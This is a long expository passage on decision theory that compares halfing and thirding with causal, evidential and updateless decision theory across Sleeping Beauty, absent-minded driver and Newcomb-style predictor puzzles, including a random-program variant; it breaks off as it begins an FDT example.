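Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, explains why halfing leads to the wrong choice here. Halfing divides a possible world's probability among the instances in it, so each instance counts for less the more of them there are. But in advance, each instance's contribution to the payment counts in full. Conitzer illustrates this with a version of Sleeping Beauty in which she presses Left or Right each time she wakes. After heads, Left earns 3 and Right earns nothing. After tails, Right earns 2 each time and Left earns nothing. A CDT player that uses halfing values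 Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so it presses Left. In advance, pressing Left every time is worth 3/2, but pressing Right every time is worth 2 because she collects twice after tails.

Conitzer proves that CDT with thirding always earns the highest expected payment in what he calls additive games. In these games, each instance's choice adds a fixed amount to the payment whatever the other instances do, and doesn't affect how many instances there are or what they see. The game with the coin-tossing predictor is additive because the copy's choice adds $1 million or nothing, and the paid player's choice adds $1,000 or nothing.

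The result also rules out many Dutch books against CDT players that use thirding. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a player would accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs one against such a player in a more general version of Sleeping Beauty, and attributes the loss to CDT giving weight to outcomes that the player knows to be impossible. Conitzer's proof still holds for additive games, so the scenario presumably violates one of the proof's conditions.

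A halfer can also deny that losing money shows her credences are wrong. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a bet, offered at every waking, that costs $40 and pays $100 if the coin landed heads. A halfer who follows CDT accepts it each time. She gains $60 after heads and loses $80 after tails, for an average loss of $10. The post defends her by arguing that she controls only her present choice, and accepting now improves her expected result by $10 whatever she does at the other waking. The same reasoning leads CDT players to two-box in the standard problem, even though one-boxers end up with more money.

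This defence should satisfy anyone who already accepts that reply on behalf of two-boxers, but it makes the argument from copies less appealing. That argument is attractive partly because it lets a CDT player one-box and collect the million. With halfing, CDT still sometimes recommends a policy that the player would have rejected in advance.

### A bet with two copies

A player that uses thirding becomes more confident that it is a copy as the number of copies rises. This may seem to let a predictor get whatever answer it wants by running enough copies.

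In a less generous version of the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the player for $101 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor runs two copies of the player and asks each for $101 as though the coin had landed heads. It uses their responses to predict whether the player would have paid after heads, and gives the player $100 only if it predicts so. A policy of paying loses $101 half the time and gains $100 half the time, an average loss of 50 cents.

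A player that hears the request may be the real player after heads or either of the two copies after tails. Thirding gives each of these a credence of 1/3. The player might then reason that paying earns $100 if it is a copy and costs $101 if it is real:

2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

On this calculation it should pay, although it would lose money if it did so every time it played.

The mistake is to credit each copy with the whole $100. The predictor pays out only once, but the calculation counts the payment twice, once for each copy. To correct it, the player needs to know how the predictor uses the two runs. Suppose that it picks one at random and lets that run settle the payment. Each copy then has a one-half chance of being the one that matters, and the expected gain from paying is

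2/3 × 1/2 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33.

CDT with thirding now recommends refusing. Agreeing has an expected loss of 33 cents for each instance that hears the request. On average 1.5 instances hear it, so the total is 50 cents, which equals the policy's expected loss calculated in advance.

A CDT agent who uses halfing also refuses to pay, but undervalues the bet. The agent assigns a credence of 1/2 to being the real player and 1/4 to being each copy, so it expects to lose $25.50 by paying. It would refuse unless the prize exceeded $202, although the bet is profitable in advance for any prize above $101.

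The predictor might instead pay the $100 only if both copies agree to pay. This game is not additive, because a copy's choice matters only if the other copy pays. A CDT player that uses thirding and expects the other copy to refuse will also refuse. But if it expects the other copy to pay, refusing would lose the entire $100, so the $33 calculation is correct and CDT recommends paying. In both cases the player does what it expects the other copy to do, although refusing is the better policy to choose in advance.

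The trouble need not come from the player's credences. Conitzer shows this with a game in which Beauty wakes exactly three times, so thirders and halfers assign the same credences. She earns $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she is sure that her choices at the other two wakings match each other, pressing Right now gains her $100 whether both are Left or both are Right. A CDT player therefore presses Right every time and earns $100, although pressing Left every time would have earned $200.

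### Counting the same choice twice

A player can also reach the $33 figure by combining thirding with EDT. Under EDT, paying is evidence that the other copy pays too, so the player counts both copies' combined payoff when it evaluates paying. Thirding has already doubled the weight of tails because there are two copies. An EDT player who uses halfing instead calculates the expected value of paying as 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $101, or −$0.50, and refuses.

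The same thing happens with the coin-tossing predictor in Newcomb's problem. Assume that the copy and the paid player always choose alike. If the predictor runs a copy, players who one-box get $999,000 more than players who two-box. If it does not, they get $1,000 less. EDT with halfing weights these two cases by s and 1 − s, which gives one-boxing an advantage of s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, exactly as in advance. With thirding, the first case counts double because it contains two instances, and EDT recommends one-boxing when

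2s × $999,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

or when s is above 1/1,999. The combinations therefore switch to one-boxing at these values of s:

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.001 | about 0.002 |
| EDT | about 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The best policy to choose in advance switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at 0.001. CDT with halfing still recommends two-boxing at some values above this because it gives the copy's choice too little weight. EDT with thirding gives that choice too much weight, so it recommends one-boxing at some values below 0.001.

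EDT with halfing can also count a choice twice if the player may receive different inputs. Conitzer gives an example with a coin that lands on heads, tails or its edge, each with probability 1/3. Beauty wakes once in a green room after heads, once in a blue room after tails, and once in each room after edge. Pressing Left earns 3 after heads or tails, and pressing Right earns 2 each time after edge. Any other press earns nothing.

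If she wakes in the green room, heads and edge are equally probable by either rule. Under EDT, pressing Right is evidence that she also presses it in the blue room, so she expects it to earn 4 if the coin landed on edge. That makes Right worth 2 and Left worth 3/2. She reasons the same way in the blue room, so she counts the 4 in both rooms although she can earn it only once. But in advance, always pressing Left is worth 2 and always pressing Right only 4/3.

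### Copies that the predictor ignores

Suppose the 75% accurate predictor runs N copies after tails instead of one, picks one at random and ignores the rest. By thirding, the player's credence that it is some copy is N/(N + 2), which approaches 1 as N grows. But only the chosen copy determines what goes into the box. The player's credence that it is that copy is 1/(N + 2), and its credence that it is the paid player is 2/(N + 2). The credence in being the paid player is twice the credence in being the chosen copy for every N, so the extra copies make no difference to the choice.

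Extra copies do make a difference with halfing. The tails world keeps its probability of one half however many instances it contains, so each extra copy reduces the player's credence that it is the copy that matters. That credence is 1/(2(N + 1)), while the two paid positions together get (N + 2)/(2(N + 1)). CDT then recommends one-boxing only if $1,000,000 is more than (N + 2) × $1,000, so N must be below 998. A predictor that runs a thousand copies and ignores all but one can make this player take both boxes, even though its accuracy is still 75% and one-boxing is still worth $499,000 more in advance. The worry that extra copies can change the recommendation is therefore justified for CDT with halfing, at least if the player divides its credence evenly among the instances in the tails world.

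Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of the result for thirding. A predictor can always run one more simulation, ignore it, and make the same forecast. The extra simulation changes the player's credences but not the policies that CDT allows. A CDT player that uses thirding therefore doesn't have to settle how many copies there are before choosing, even in Neal's example of a computer that duplicates every operation, provided that it counts the duplicate runs' effect on the box only once.

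## Choosing as a possible copy and choosing a policy in advance

A CDT player that uses thirding always follows the policy that is best to choose in advance in additive games, but it can settle on a worse one when the choices of its instances interact. A theorem from economics explains both results. The policy that is best to choose in advance is always one that such a player could follow, but there may be other policies it could follow too.

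### The theorem

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the theorem in 1997, in a paper about people who forget their earlier choices. Cooper and colleagues restate it for copies. If everything that depends on the player's policy does so through exact copies of the player, then every best policy in advance is self-confirming for CDT with thirding. (A puzzle about randomly paired programs, discussed later, seems at first to contradict this.)

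A policy is self-confirming if a CDT player that expects its other instances to follow the policy has no reason to deviate from it. To check this, the player assumes that it follows the policy and works out its credences by thirding. It then calculates the value of each act at this one instance while every other instance keeps to the policy. The policy is self-confirming if every act it might produce has the highest value. For example, a policy of one-boxing 90% of the time is self-confirming only if one-boxing and two-boxing have the same value.

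*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) reaches the same result from updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT player works out the best policy in advance and then applies it to the input it receives, so it doesn't need to ask which instance it is. "SIA" stands for the self-indication assumption, another name for thirding. A "memoryless Cartesian environment" is a game in which the player repeatedly receives an input and acts on it, with no memory of earlier rounds. Newcomb's problem fits this description if the predictor runs a copy, since the copy and the paid player can each count as one round.

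### Why the best policy is self-confirming

Suppose that the player changes its policy very slightly. At each instance, it now has a small probability ε of performing some act A instead of following the original policy. Cooper and colleagues prove the theorem by counting how many instances deviate in this way:

- If no instance deviates, the payment is the same as before.
- If exactly one deviates, the payment changes by whatever is gained from performing A there while the others follow the original policy.
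- The probability that two or more deviate is of the order of ε², which is too small to matter. If ε is one in a million, two given instances both deviate about once in a trillion games.

Only single deviations therefore count. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the player is in position s, and G(s) the gain from performing A there once. The probability of a single deviation at s is about ε × N(s), so the expected payment changes by about

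ε × the sum of N(s) × G(s) over all positions.

By thirding, the player's credence that it is in position s is N(s)/N, where N is the expected number of instances in total. The sum is therefore N times the average of G(s), weighted by the player's credences. This average is exactly what a CDT player expects to gain by performing A now, so

change in expected payment ≈ ε × N × gain expected under CDT.

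If a CDT player could gain by departing from the policy, a small change of policy would raise the payment expected in advance, because ε and N are both positive. The policy would then not have been the best one, so the best policy must be self-confirming. If the player can receive several inputs, the same argument applies to each input in turn, with the player's responses to the others held fixed.

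The formula holds for the predictor that runs a copy with probability s. The expected number of instances is 1 + s, and the advantage of one-boxing in advance is 1 + s times its advantage under CDT with thirding. Halfing weights the positions differently, so its sum can have the opposite sign.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later turned the argument into an exact test. A policy is self-confirming if and only if the expected payment does not start to rise as the player moves from the policy towards any of the available acts. Conitzer's result for additive games fits this test. With a single input, the graph of expected payment in an additive game against p, the probability of one-boxing, is a straight line, so if no small change improves a policy, no large change does either. In other games the graph may curve, and a policy can then pass the test when it is better only than nearby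 policies, or even when it is worse than all of them.

### What the player controls

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrated their paper with an absent-minded driver. The driver passes two motorway exits that look the same, and cannot remember at the second whether he has already passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, the trip is worth

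4p(1 − p) + p²

in advance. The best value of p is 2/3, which makes the trip worth 4/3.

This policy passes the test. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first. If he continues from the first exit, his expected payoff is 2, if he follows the policy at the second. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, or 8/5. Leaving is worth 2/5 × 4, which is also 8/5.

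The theorem fails if the driver cannot randomize. Always continuing is then the best policy, since it is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0. But a driver who expects to continue thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 to him and continuing only 1. Always leaving is not self-confirming either, because a driver who expects to leave knows he is at the first exit, and if he continued just once he would leave at the second and get 4.

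The theorem also assumes that the driver controls only what he does at the present exit. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) discuss this assumption in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry had argued that a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there, and that he could coordinate the two choices only before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein find this plausible but see no need to accept it. They ask why the driver should assume that changing his mind now has no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances.

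If the driver can instead set his probability of continuing for this exit and any later one, he will want to replace the policy that is best in advance. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that a program makes his choices, and that at each exit he may replace it with another for the rest of the trip. Suppose that the program follows the best policy in advance, which is to continue with probability 2/3, and that he has not replaced it before. At an exit, keeping it is worth 1.6 to him, but switching to a program that continues with probability 1/3 is worth 1.8, although that program is worth only 1 in advance. The only policy he would never want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 in advance.

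The assumption is easier to defend in Newcomb's problem. A driver at the first exit may well be able to decide what he will do at the second, but a copy can't alter the paid player's decision procedure, and the paid player chooses too late to alter what the copy did. A defender of EDT can still object that each instance's choice is evidence about the other's.

### A predictor that follows the majority of three copies

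Neal describes a case in which the best policy leaves a little to chance. His predictor cannot simulate the player perfectly, so it runs three copies with some randomness in each and fills the opaque box if at least two of them one-box. Neal considers only players who deliberately randomise, and he assumes that every instance one-boxes with the same probability p. The probability of a full box is

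q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the expected payment is q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. As p increases, the payment changes at a rate of

$6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − $1,000.

This is zero when p(1 − p) is 1/6,000. The payment is highest at p = 0.999833, where it is $1,000,000.08.

A player who always one-boxes gets exactly $1,000,000, so randomising gains eight cents on average. Randomising helps because the predictor ignores a single copy that two-boxes. The paid player takes the extra $1,000 about once in 6,000 games, which is worth 17 cents on average. At least two copies two-box about once in 12 million games, which costs about eight cents on average. Neal concludes that it is wrong to treat the copies and the paid player as one person who must make a single choice, since they do better if their choices can differ.

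Each instance has a credence of 3/4 that it is a copy and 1/4 that it is the paid player. A copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is a quarter of the rate of change above, as expected with four instances. It is zero at p = 0.999833, so the best policy is self-confirming. Neal adds that the policy is stable. If p were slightly higher, two-boxing would be worth more and the player would lower p again. If p were slightly lower, the player would raise it.

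Neal's formula also makes always two-boxing self-confirming, though he does not mention it. If p is 0, the other two copies both two-box, so the box stays empty whatever this copy does. One-boxing then gains nothing if the player is a copy and loses $1,000 if it is the paid player, an expected loss of $250. A CDT player that expects its other instances to two-box will therefore two-box as well, and the paid player gets $1,000.

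The formula is also zero at a second value of p, close to 0:

| Probability of one-boxing | Expected payment | Gain from one-boxing at one instance | Self-confirming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000.00 | −$250 | Yes |
| 0.000167 | $999.92 | $0 | Yes, but unstable |
| 0.999833 | $1,000,000.08 | $0 | Yes |
| 1 | $1,000,000.00 | −$250 | No |

If the other two copies agree, no single copy can change the outcome, so the player might as well take the extra $1,000 in case it is the paid player. This is why always two-boxing passes the test and always one-boxing fails. Changing the rule for self-locating credence would not help, because there are always four instances, so halfing and thirding give the same credences.

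However, a player is unlikely to get stuck at two-boxing by accident, because it would have to be almost certain that the other copies will two-box. If it thinks each of them has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one-boxing, perhaps through a slip or a change of heart, its own choice is decisive often enough to make one-boxing worthwhile.

### How UDT avoids the worse policies

Taylor compares the worse self-confirming policies to bad equilibria in games where everybody wants the same outcome. Two people who want to meet may each go to the less convenient café because each expects the other to be there. Neither can improve matters alone, but they could by changing their plans together.

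*CDT=EDT=UDT*, a 2019 forum post, describes what UDT adds to CDT with thirding as "coordination". One reader thought this understated the problem and gave a simpler example of reasoning that the reader called "obviously crazy". An absent-minded driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both, so he should always continue. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he concludes that he is at the first one and that, if he continued, he would leave at the second and get 0. He therefore leaves at the first exit and gets 1.

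A defender of CDT could reply that the driver reasons correctly from a bad expectation, and that if he expected to continue, he would continue. This is true, but CDT gives him no grounds for expecting one action rather than the other. He could make it a rule to expect the best of the self-confirming policies, which by the theorem is also the best policy in advance. But to find it, he would have to compare whole policies by their value in advance, as a UDT player does. Taylor accordingly describes UDT as CDT with thirding plus some method of ensuring that the policy is the best overall.

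EDT can also avoid the driver's mistake if it evaluates policies and uses halfing. In a comment on Taylor's post, Oesterheld shows that this combination gives each policy exactly the value it has in advance when there is only one possible input. EDT assumes that all the instances in a course of events change together, so the shares that halfing gives them add up to the original probability. With Neal's three copies, such a player compares values of p directly and chooses 0.999833.

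With more than one input, EDT can also keep a policy that isn't the best one. Drescher's predictor with transparent boxes shows one copy a full box and another an empty box, and puts in the million only if both copies take one box. A player that two-boxes whatever it sees earns $1,000. If it changes only its response to a full box, the copy that sees an empty box still two-boxes, so the real box stays empty. If it changes only its response to an empty box, the real box still stays empty and the player gives up the $1,000. It has to change both responses to earn $1,000,000. Oesterheld's version of EDT changes one response at a time, and neither change alone increases the player's earnings, so the player keeps two-boxing.

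The original version of *CDT=EDT=UDT* treated CDT with thirding, EDT with halfing and a simple form of UDT as equivalent. Wei Dai objected that they differ in how well they coordinate instances of an agent, and the post's author agreed. CDT with thirding can fail to coordinate instances that receive the same input. EDT with halfing can coordinate those but not instances that receive different inputs, and UDT can probably coordinate both.

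Both theories also need the player to doubt what it sees. The post points out that the usual model of a decision treats whatever the player observes as true. A player modelled this way would take the sight of a million dollars as proof that the money was there, and could never suspect that it was a copy looking at a hypothetical box. Taylor's model avoids the problem because the player learns from an input only that it is in one of the positions where that input occurs.

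### Predictors that run no copy

The theorem covers only predictors that run exact copies, and Cooper and colleagues ask whether it can be extended to others. They describe the predictor with a dependence function F, which takes the player's policy and returns the predictor's. F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the box when the player one-boxes with probability p. F can also describe a twin who thinks like the player, in which case it returns the twin's policy. F only has to represent what the player believes about the predictor or twin, given the player's own policy, so it need not represent a causal effect.

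If the predictor follows a single copy, F(p) = p. Neal's majority predictor has F(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and a 75% accurate predictor has F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. A predictor that runs no copies might also have one of these functions, and the player can then treat it as if it ran copies.

This works whenever the predictor's behaviour could have come from sampling a fixed number of acts from the player's policy and applying a rule, possibly a random one, to the results. The probability of any particular sequence of results is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. The probability of a full box, F(p), and the probability of an empty box, 1 − F(p), must therefore both be polynomials that can be written as sums of such products with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove that every function F that meets this requirement can be produced by such sampling.

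Some simple functions meet only one of the conditions. Suppose a predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 4p(1 − p), so that a player who tosses a fair coin is certain to find it full. A player who always two-boxes finds it empty, so a rule based on N samples would have to leave the box empty whenever all N were two-boxing. But the coin-tosser would produce N two-boxing samples with probability 1/2ᴺ, and so could not be certain of a full box. F(p) is a product of the right kind, but 1 − F(p) cannot be written without a negative coefficient.

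The player usually has a choice of models. It can think of a 75% accurate predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to run a copy, as before, with a credence of 1/3 that it is the copy and an advantage of $332,667 for one-boxing. Or it can think of the predictor as always running a copy but following its choice only three times in four. Its credence is then 1/2, and the advantage is

1/2 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500.

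One-boxing is the better choice in both models. The expected number of instances is 1.5 in the first model and 2 in the second. Multiplying each number by that model's advantage for one-boxing gives $499,000 in both cases, which is also the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing when the policy is chosen in advance.

If the predictor uses group statistics, neither 1/3 nor 1/2 is the probability of anything that could have happened. Someone who thinks a player might really be the forecast in the predictor's mind can accept one of these credences, but it is hard to see what would make one right rather than the other. For everyone else, these numbers are a way to calculate the best policy in advance. A defender of CDT who knows that no copy exists has no reason to stop two-boxing.

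### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues test their method on a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Each must either cooperate, by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Theodora makes the decision twice, because she has to take a sleeping drug that prevents her from remembering the first time. If she defects on either occasion, it counts as defecting. Dorothea's payoffs are:

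| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating always costs Dorothea 2, and Theodora's cooperation is always worth 3 to her. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is thus rather like her sister but less decisive. Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so only five times in six on each occasion. The expected value of Dorothea's policy is

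2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

F(p) is squared because Theodora has to cooperate twice. With the square, the best value of p is about 0.88, as Cooper and colleagues state. Some text versions of the paper leave out the square in one place, which would put the best value at about 0.79.

F has a negative coefficient as written above, but it can be rewritten as

F(p) = 5/6 × Pr(at least two of three samples cooperate) + 1/6 × Pr(at most one does).

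Dorothea can therefore imagine that Theodora runs three copies of her at each awakening, and that five times in six Theodora does what most of the copies do and otherwise does the opposite. That makes six copies and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the copies.

If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a copy, her choice matters only when the other two copies at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p), and the benefit is 3. Multiplying these together gives 4p(1 − p)F(p), so the expected gain from cooperating is

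6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2.

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88. As with Neal's predictor, not every self-confirming policy is a good one:

| Probability of cooperating | Expected value | Self-confirming? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The policy at 0.36 is the worst possible one. It passes the test because the expected value is flat there, so Dorothea sees no gain in cooperating slightly more or slightly less. She would still be unlikely to stay there, because after a small move in either direction she would want to keep moving that way.

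### Functions that copies cannot reproduce exactly

In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks this is also the probability that Theodora cooperates both times, so on each occasion

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

The expected value of her policy is 2 + (3 − 2) × (0.8p + 0.1), or 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always intend to cooperate. But no fixed number of copies can reproduce a square root exactly, because a square root is not a polynomial.

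One solution is for Dorothea to approximate F by imagining that Theodora runs N copies, sees what fraction of them cooperate, and applies F to that fraction. If F is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, she can make the approximation as close as she likes by increasing N. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when N is large enough, always cooperating is the only self-confirming policy. However, an approximation can be very close to F and still have many small ripples, each of which may create a new self-confirming policy unrelated to the original problem.

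Their other solution uses the fact that the theorem's proof concerns only small changes of policy. A model of copies therefore has to match F only near the policy that Dorothea expects to follow. Such a match is possible whenever F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every point. The number of imagined copies may then vary from policy to policy.

The player can also reason without imagining copies. In what Cooper and colleagues call generalised generalised thirding, the player takes the expected number of times each position occurs, as in ordinary thirding, and multiplies it by a weight. The weight reflects how strongly whoever acts in that position responds to changes in the player's policy. The player must also consider that its act may only partly change the other's behaviour.

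In the second version of the example, Dorothea can give herself a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two awakenings a weight of 2. Her credence that she is herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

This is positive whatever policy she expects to follow, so always cooperating is again the only self-confirming policy. Multiplying 1/6 by the total weight of 4.8 gives 0.8, the rate at which her expected value rises with p. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy to choose in advance is self-confirming whenever F is differentiable, though, as before, other policies may be self-confirming too.

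### Where the agreement ends

No reasonable choice of credences makes the result hold if F has jumps. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which the predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it forecasts that the player will drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the best policy in advance is never to drink.

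This policy is not self-confirming. A player that expects never to drink must conclude that the wine is safe. If it is the real player, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the forecast in the predictor's mind, choosing to drink would poison the wine, but this would do no harm because the real player won't drink it. Drinking therefore looks better as long as the player gives any credence to being real. The player could avoid this conclusion only by giving some credence to facing poisoned wine, which it knows cannot happen under its policy.

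The proof fails here because a tiny change of policy has a large effect on the predictor. If the player raises the probability of drinking from zero to one in a billion, the predictor is certain to poison the wine. A predictor that learned about the player only by watching copies could not react this way, because with a probability that small, a finite number of copies would probably include none that drank. The best policy against such a predictor would be to drink very rarely, and the theorem would hold.

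The theorem also requires the instances to randomise independently. Suppose a player can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or pay nothing and take neither. The predictor runs a copy and puts $3 in whichever box the copy does not take. If the copy takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random. A player who tosses a coin to choose a box wins the $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents, and this policy is self-confirming.

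But if the copy's coin always lands the same way as the real player's, the player always picks the empty box and loses $1. This could happen to a program if both runs used the same list of random numbers. The best policy is then to take neither box. But a player that expects to follow this policy thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so paying $1 for one of them seems to give an average profit of 50 cents. The policy is therefore not self-confirming, even though every instance is an exact copy.

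## A program matched with one drawn at random

Every predictor so far has responded to the particular player in front of it. The forum user Tapatakt (2025), in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, describes one that instead draws a program at random and fills the opaque box according to what that program does. Occasionally it draws the player's own program. The player can tell when the two programs match, but it then does not know whether it is filling the box, collecting the money or doing both.

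### How the game works

The programs come from a fixed set of N. Each takes two whole numbers as input and answers either "take 1 box" or "take 2 boxes". It must answer within a set number of steps, which can be enormous, and it must not contain code that never runs. Without this last condition the set would be infinite, because adding such code to a program would always make a new one. Each program has its own number in a fixed list.

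The game then runs as follows:

1. A programmer picks a program from the set and submits it as the paid program, b.
2. The predictor draws a program, a, from the same set. Every program is equally likely to come up, including b.
3. The predictor runs a, giving it a's own number twice.
4. If a takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If a takes both, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual.
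5. The predictor runs b, giving it b's number followed by a's number. Program b receives whatever is in the boxes it takes.

Tapatakt asks what b should do if its two numbers are equal and it wants as much money as possible, and what the programmer should make b do in that case.

The answers seem to differ. If the numbers are equal, the predictor has already run b's code on the input b now has, just as a predictor with a perfect copy would, so it seems b should take one box. But the programmer earns more on average by submitting a program that always takes both.

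### What a running program can work out

In the original problem, the player knows that its decision determines what it is paid. One of Tapatakt's readers pointed out that a running program in this game does not know that, because it could be a, b or both.

The program can sometimes tell from the two numbers whether it is a or b. If they differ, it must be b, since a always sees the same number twice. In that case a different program determined what is in the box, so b should take both boxes.

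If the numbers are equal, the program must be a, whatever else it is, because b sees two equal numbers only when the predictor has drawn b itself. The program can therefore be sure that its response to this input settles what goes into the box. It can't tell whether it is also b or, if it is, which of its two runs is now under way. This leaves three possibilities:

| What this run does | Who receives the money | Effect of one-boxing on the payment |
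|---|---|---|
| Fills the box for a different program | The other program | +$1,000,000 |
| Fills the box for the same program | The same program, in its other run | +$1,000,000 |
| Collects the money | This run | −$1,000 |

Neal's copy fills the box for another instance of itself, but here a program may be filling it for a different program, so it needs some reason to care what that program gets. Tapatakt stipulates that a running program wants b to receive as much as possible, whichever program b is.

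A reader objected that almost none of the programs in such a set would have goals. Tapatakt answered that the programmer wrote b to pursue money, and that a program of this kind, if it happens to be a, still has the goal of getting the money for b. This settles the goal of the program doing the reasoning. The other programs don't need goals, because the predictor needs only an answer from the program it draws.

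### What the programmer should submit

A set of two programs is enough to produce the conflict. Both take two boxes when their numbers differ. When the numbers are equal, the one-boxer takes one box and the two-boxer takes both. One of Tapatakt's readers worked out what a programmer can expect from each:

| Program submitted | If the predictor draws the one-boxer | If the predictor draws the two-boxer | Average |
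|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Two-boxer | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

The two-boxer earns at least as much whichever program the predictor draws, and on average it earns $500 more. This dominance argument is less controversial than the one in Newcomb's problem. The programmer's decision neither influences the draw nor gives evidence about it, so EDT and CDT agree that the programmer should submit the two-boxer.

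The same four payments can also be sorted by whether the numbers match. With equal numbers, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. With different numbers, the one-boxer gets $1,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,001,000. The one-boxer therefore gets $999,000 more than the two-boxer when matched with itself and $1,000,000 less when matched with the other program, which a reader described as an "evil twin". For every program that fills the box when the numbers are equal, the set contains one that leaves it empty, and the predictor is equally likely to draw either.

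The calculation is much the same for N programs. Suppose that K of them take one box when they see their own number twice. The box is full with probability K/N, whatever the programmer submits. The expected payments are:

- Two-boxer: K/N × $1,000,000 + $1,000
- One-boxer: K/N × $1,000,000 + $1,000 − $1,000/N

The one-boxer gives up the $1,000 only when the predictor draws it, which happens once in N games. Submitting the two-boxer therefore gains $1,000/N.

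This result requires that the submitted program is already in the set, which Tapatakt had to clarify for a reader. If the predictor instead added the submitted program to a set of N others, submitting a one-boxer would also add a program that fills the box. The draw would pick it with probability 1/(N + 1), so submitting it would gain $999,000/(N + 1). The reader who did the calculation for two programs thought the intuition for one-boxing was "cheating a little" in this way, because it assumes that b can increase the number of one-boxers in the set.

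Another reader regretted spending an hour on the problem because the sum at stake is unimaginably small when N is as large as Tapatakt proposes. Even with only a hundred thousand programs, it is one cent. But the number of programs affects only how much the programmer loses by submitting the one-boxer. The puzzle is the same with two programs, when the loss is $500.

A more technical complaint is that many of the programs could not play the game, because they would run out of time before they could check whether their two numbers were equal. The number of programs grows exponentially with the number of steps they may take, so each program's number has about as many digits as the program has steps to read it. Tapatakt accepted the complaint and suggested telling b only whether the two programs are the same, and always telling a that they are.

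### Keeping commitments that would have been good to make

Tapatakt compares three arguments for one-boxing when a predictor runs a copy of the player. According to the first, the player should act on the commitments it would have been good to make in advance. According to the second, it should choose on behalf of every instance of its decision function, and according to the third, it should allow for the chance that it is the copy. When a program sees two equal numbers in this game, the first argument supports two-boxing and the other two support one-boxing.

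The argument from commitment starts from the fact that nobody can think through every situation beforehand. A player can still adopt a general rule of keeping any commitment that it would have been good to make. In the standard problem, a commitment to one-box is worth making if the predictor responds to it, so the player one-boxes. In the random-program game, the best commitment is the one the programmer would choose, which is to take both boxes every time.

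This advice seems strange for a program that has just seen two equal numbers. If it is the paid run, it can work out that the box is empty, because the predictor ran the same code and got the same answer. It will get $1,000, while a one-boxer in its position would have got $1,000,000. The two-boxer makes up for this in games where the predictor draws the one-boxer, because it then collects $1,001,000.

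Tapatakt considers this argument the closest to updateless decision theory (UDT). Tapatakt finds UDT's advice more counterintuitive here than in any other problem, and is less confident in UDT as a result.

### Choosing for every instance of the function

Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends one-boxing. It shares its guiding principle with timeless decision theory. The *Newcomb's Problem* page on the forum LessWrong states this principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

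Hebbar (2026), in *Operationalizing FDT*, shows how a player would apply this to a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. A predictor will rescue a stranded traveller only if it forecasts that the traveller will pay once safe. Being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. The traveller reasons in four steps:
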